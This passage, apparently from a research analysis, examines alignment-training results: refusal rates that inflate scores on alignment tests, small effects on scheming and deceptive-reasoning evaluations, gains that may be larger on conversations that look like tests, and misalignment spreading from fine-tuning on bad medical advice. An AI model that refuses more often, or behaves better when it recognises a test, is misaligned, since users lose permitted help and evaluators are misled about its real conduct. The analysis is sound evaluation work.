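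Part of OpenAI's improvement came from refusals. The trained model refused to answer 23.9% of the time on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, the rates were 2.7% and 1.5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average gain of 0.110 across 20 evaluations when they counted only cases in which neither model refused. Seven of those evaluations measure the trained traits themselves, and without them the average gain is 0.061. In the same no-refusal cases, the trained model scored 0.002 better on a test of scheming and 0.003 worse on a test of deceptive reasoning, so refusals may explain most of any improvement on those two tests.

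The gains were also smaller on the 16 evaluations built from real user traffic, averaging 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The models may have had less room to improve on ordinary traffic, or the training may have helped most on conversations that look like tests.

### Do good and bad data spread equally?

The two medical experiments share two tests. Training on bad medical advice lowered the score on the misalignment test by 0.36 and the score on alignment questions by 0.46. Rewarding good conduct in health conversations raised these scores by only 0.037 and 0.043, and the first gain was not statistically significant. The bad data seems to have generalized to these tests about ten times as strongly.

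But the baseline in the second experiment already scored 0.840 and 0.940 on these tests, so it had little room to improve. Liu and colleagues' formula adjusts for this by dividing each gain by the largest gain possible, which gives 0.037/0.160, or 0.23, and 0.043/0.060, or 0.72. If the model trained on bad advice started from similar levels, its scores would be about −0.43 and −0.49. Bad data would then appear to have the larger effect on the first test, and good data on the second.

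The two kinds of data also made up different shares of the training data. The bad advice had its own fine-tuning run, while the health conversations were 5% of a longer run, and their effect is measured against a model that was also still being trained. A fair comparison would start with two copies of one model and train them by the same method on the same medical questions, one with good answers and the other with an equal number of bad ones. It would use tests on which the model starts near 0.5, so that its score could rise or fall by the same amount.

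A model that already behaves well has more room to get worse than to improve, which matters in practice even if the two kinds of data are equally powerful. More fairness data can add only a little to a score of 0.94, while training on a batch of careless hiring advice could cut it by nearly half, including on subjects unrelated to hiring.
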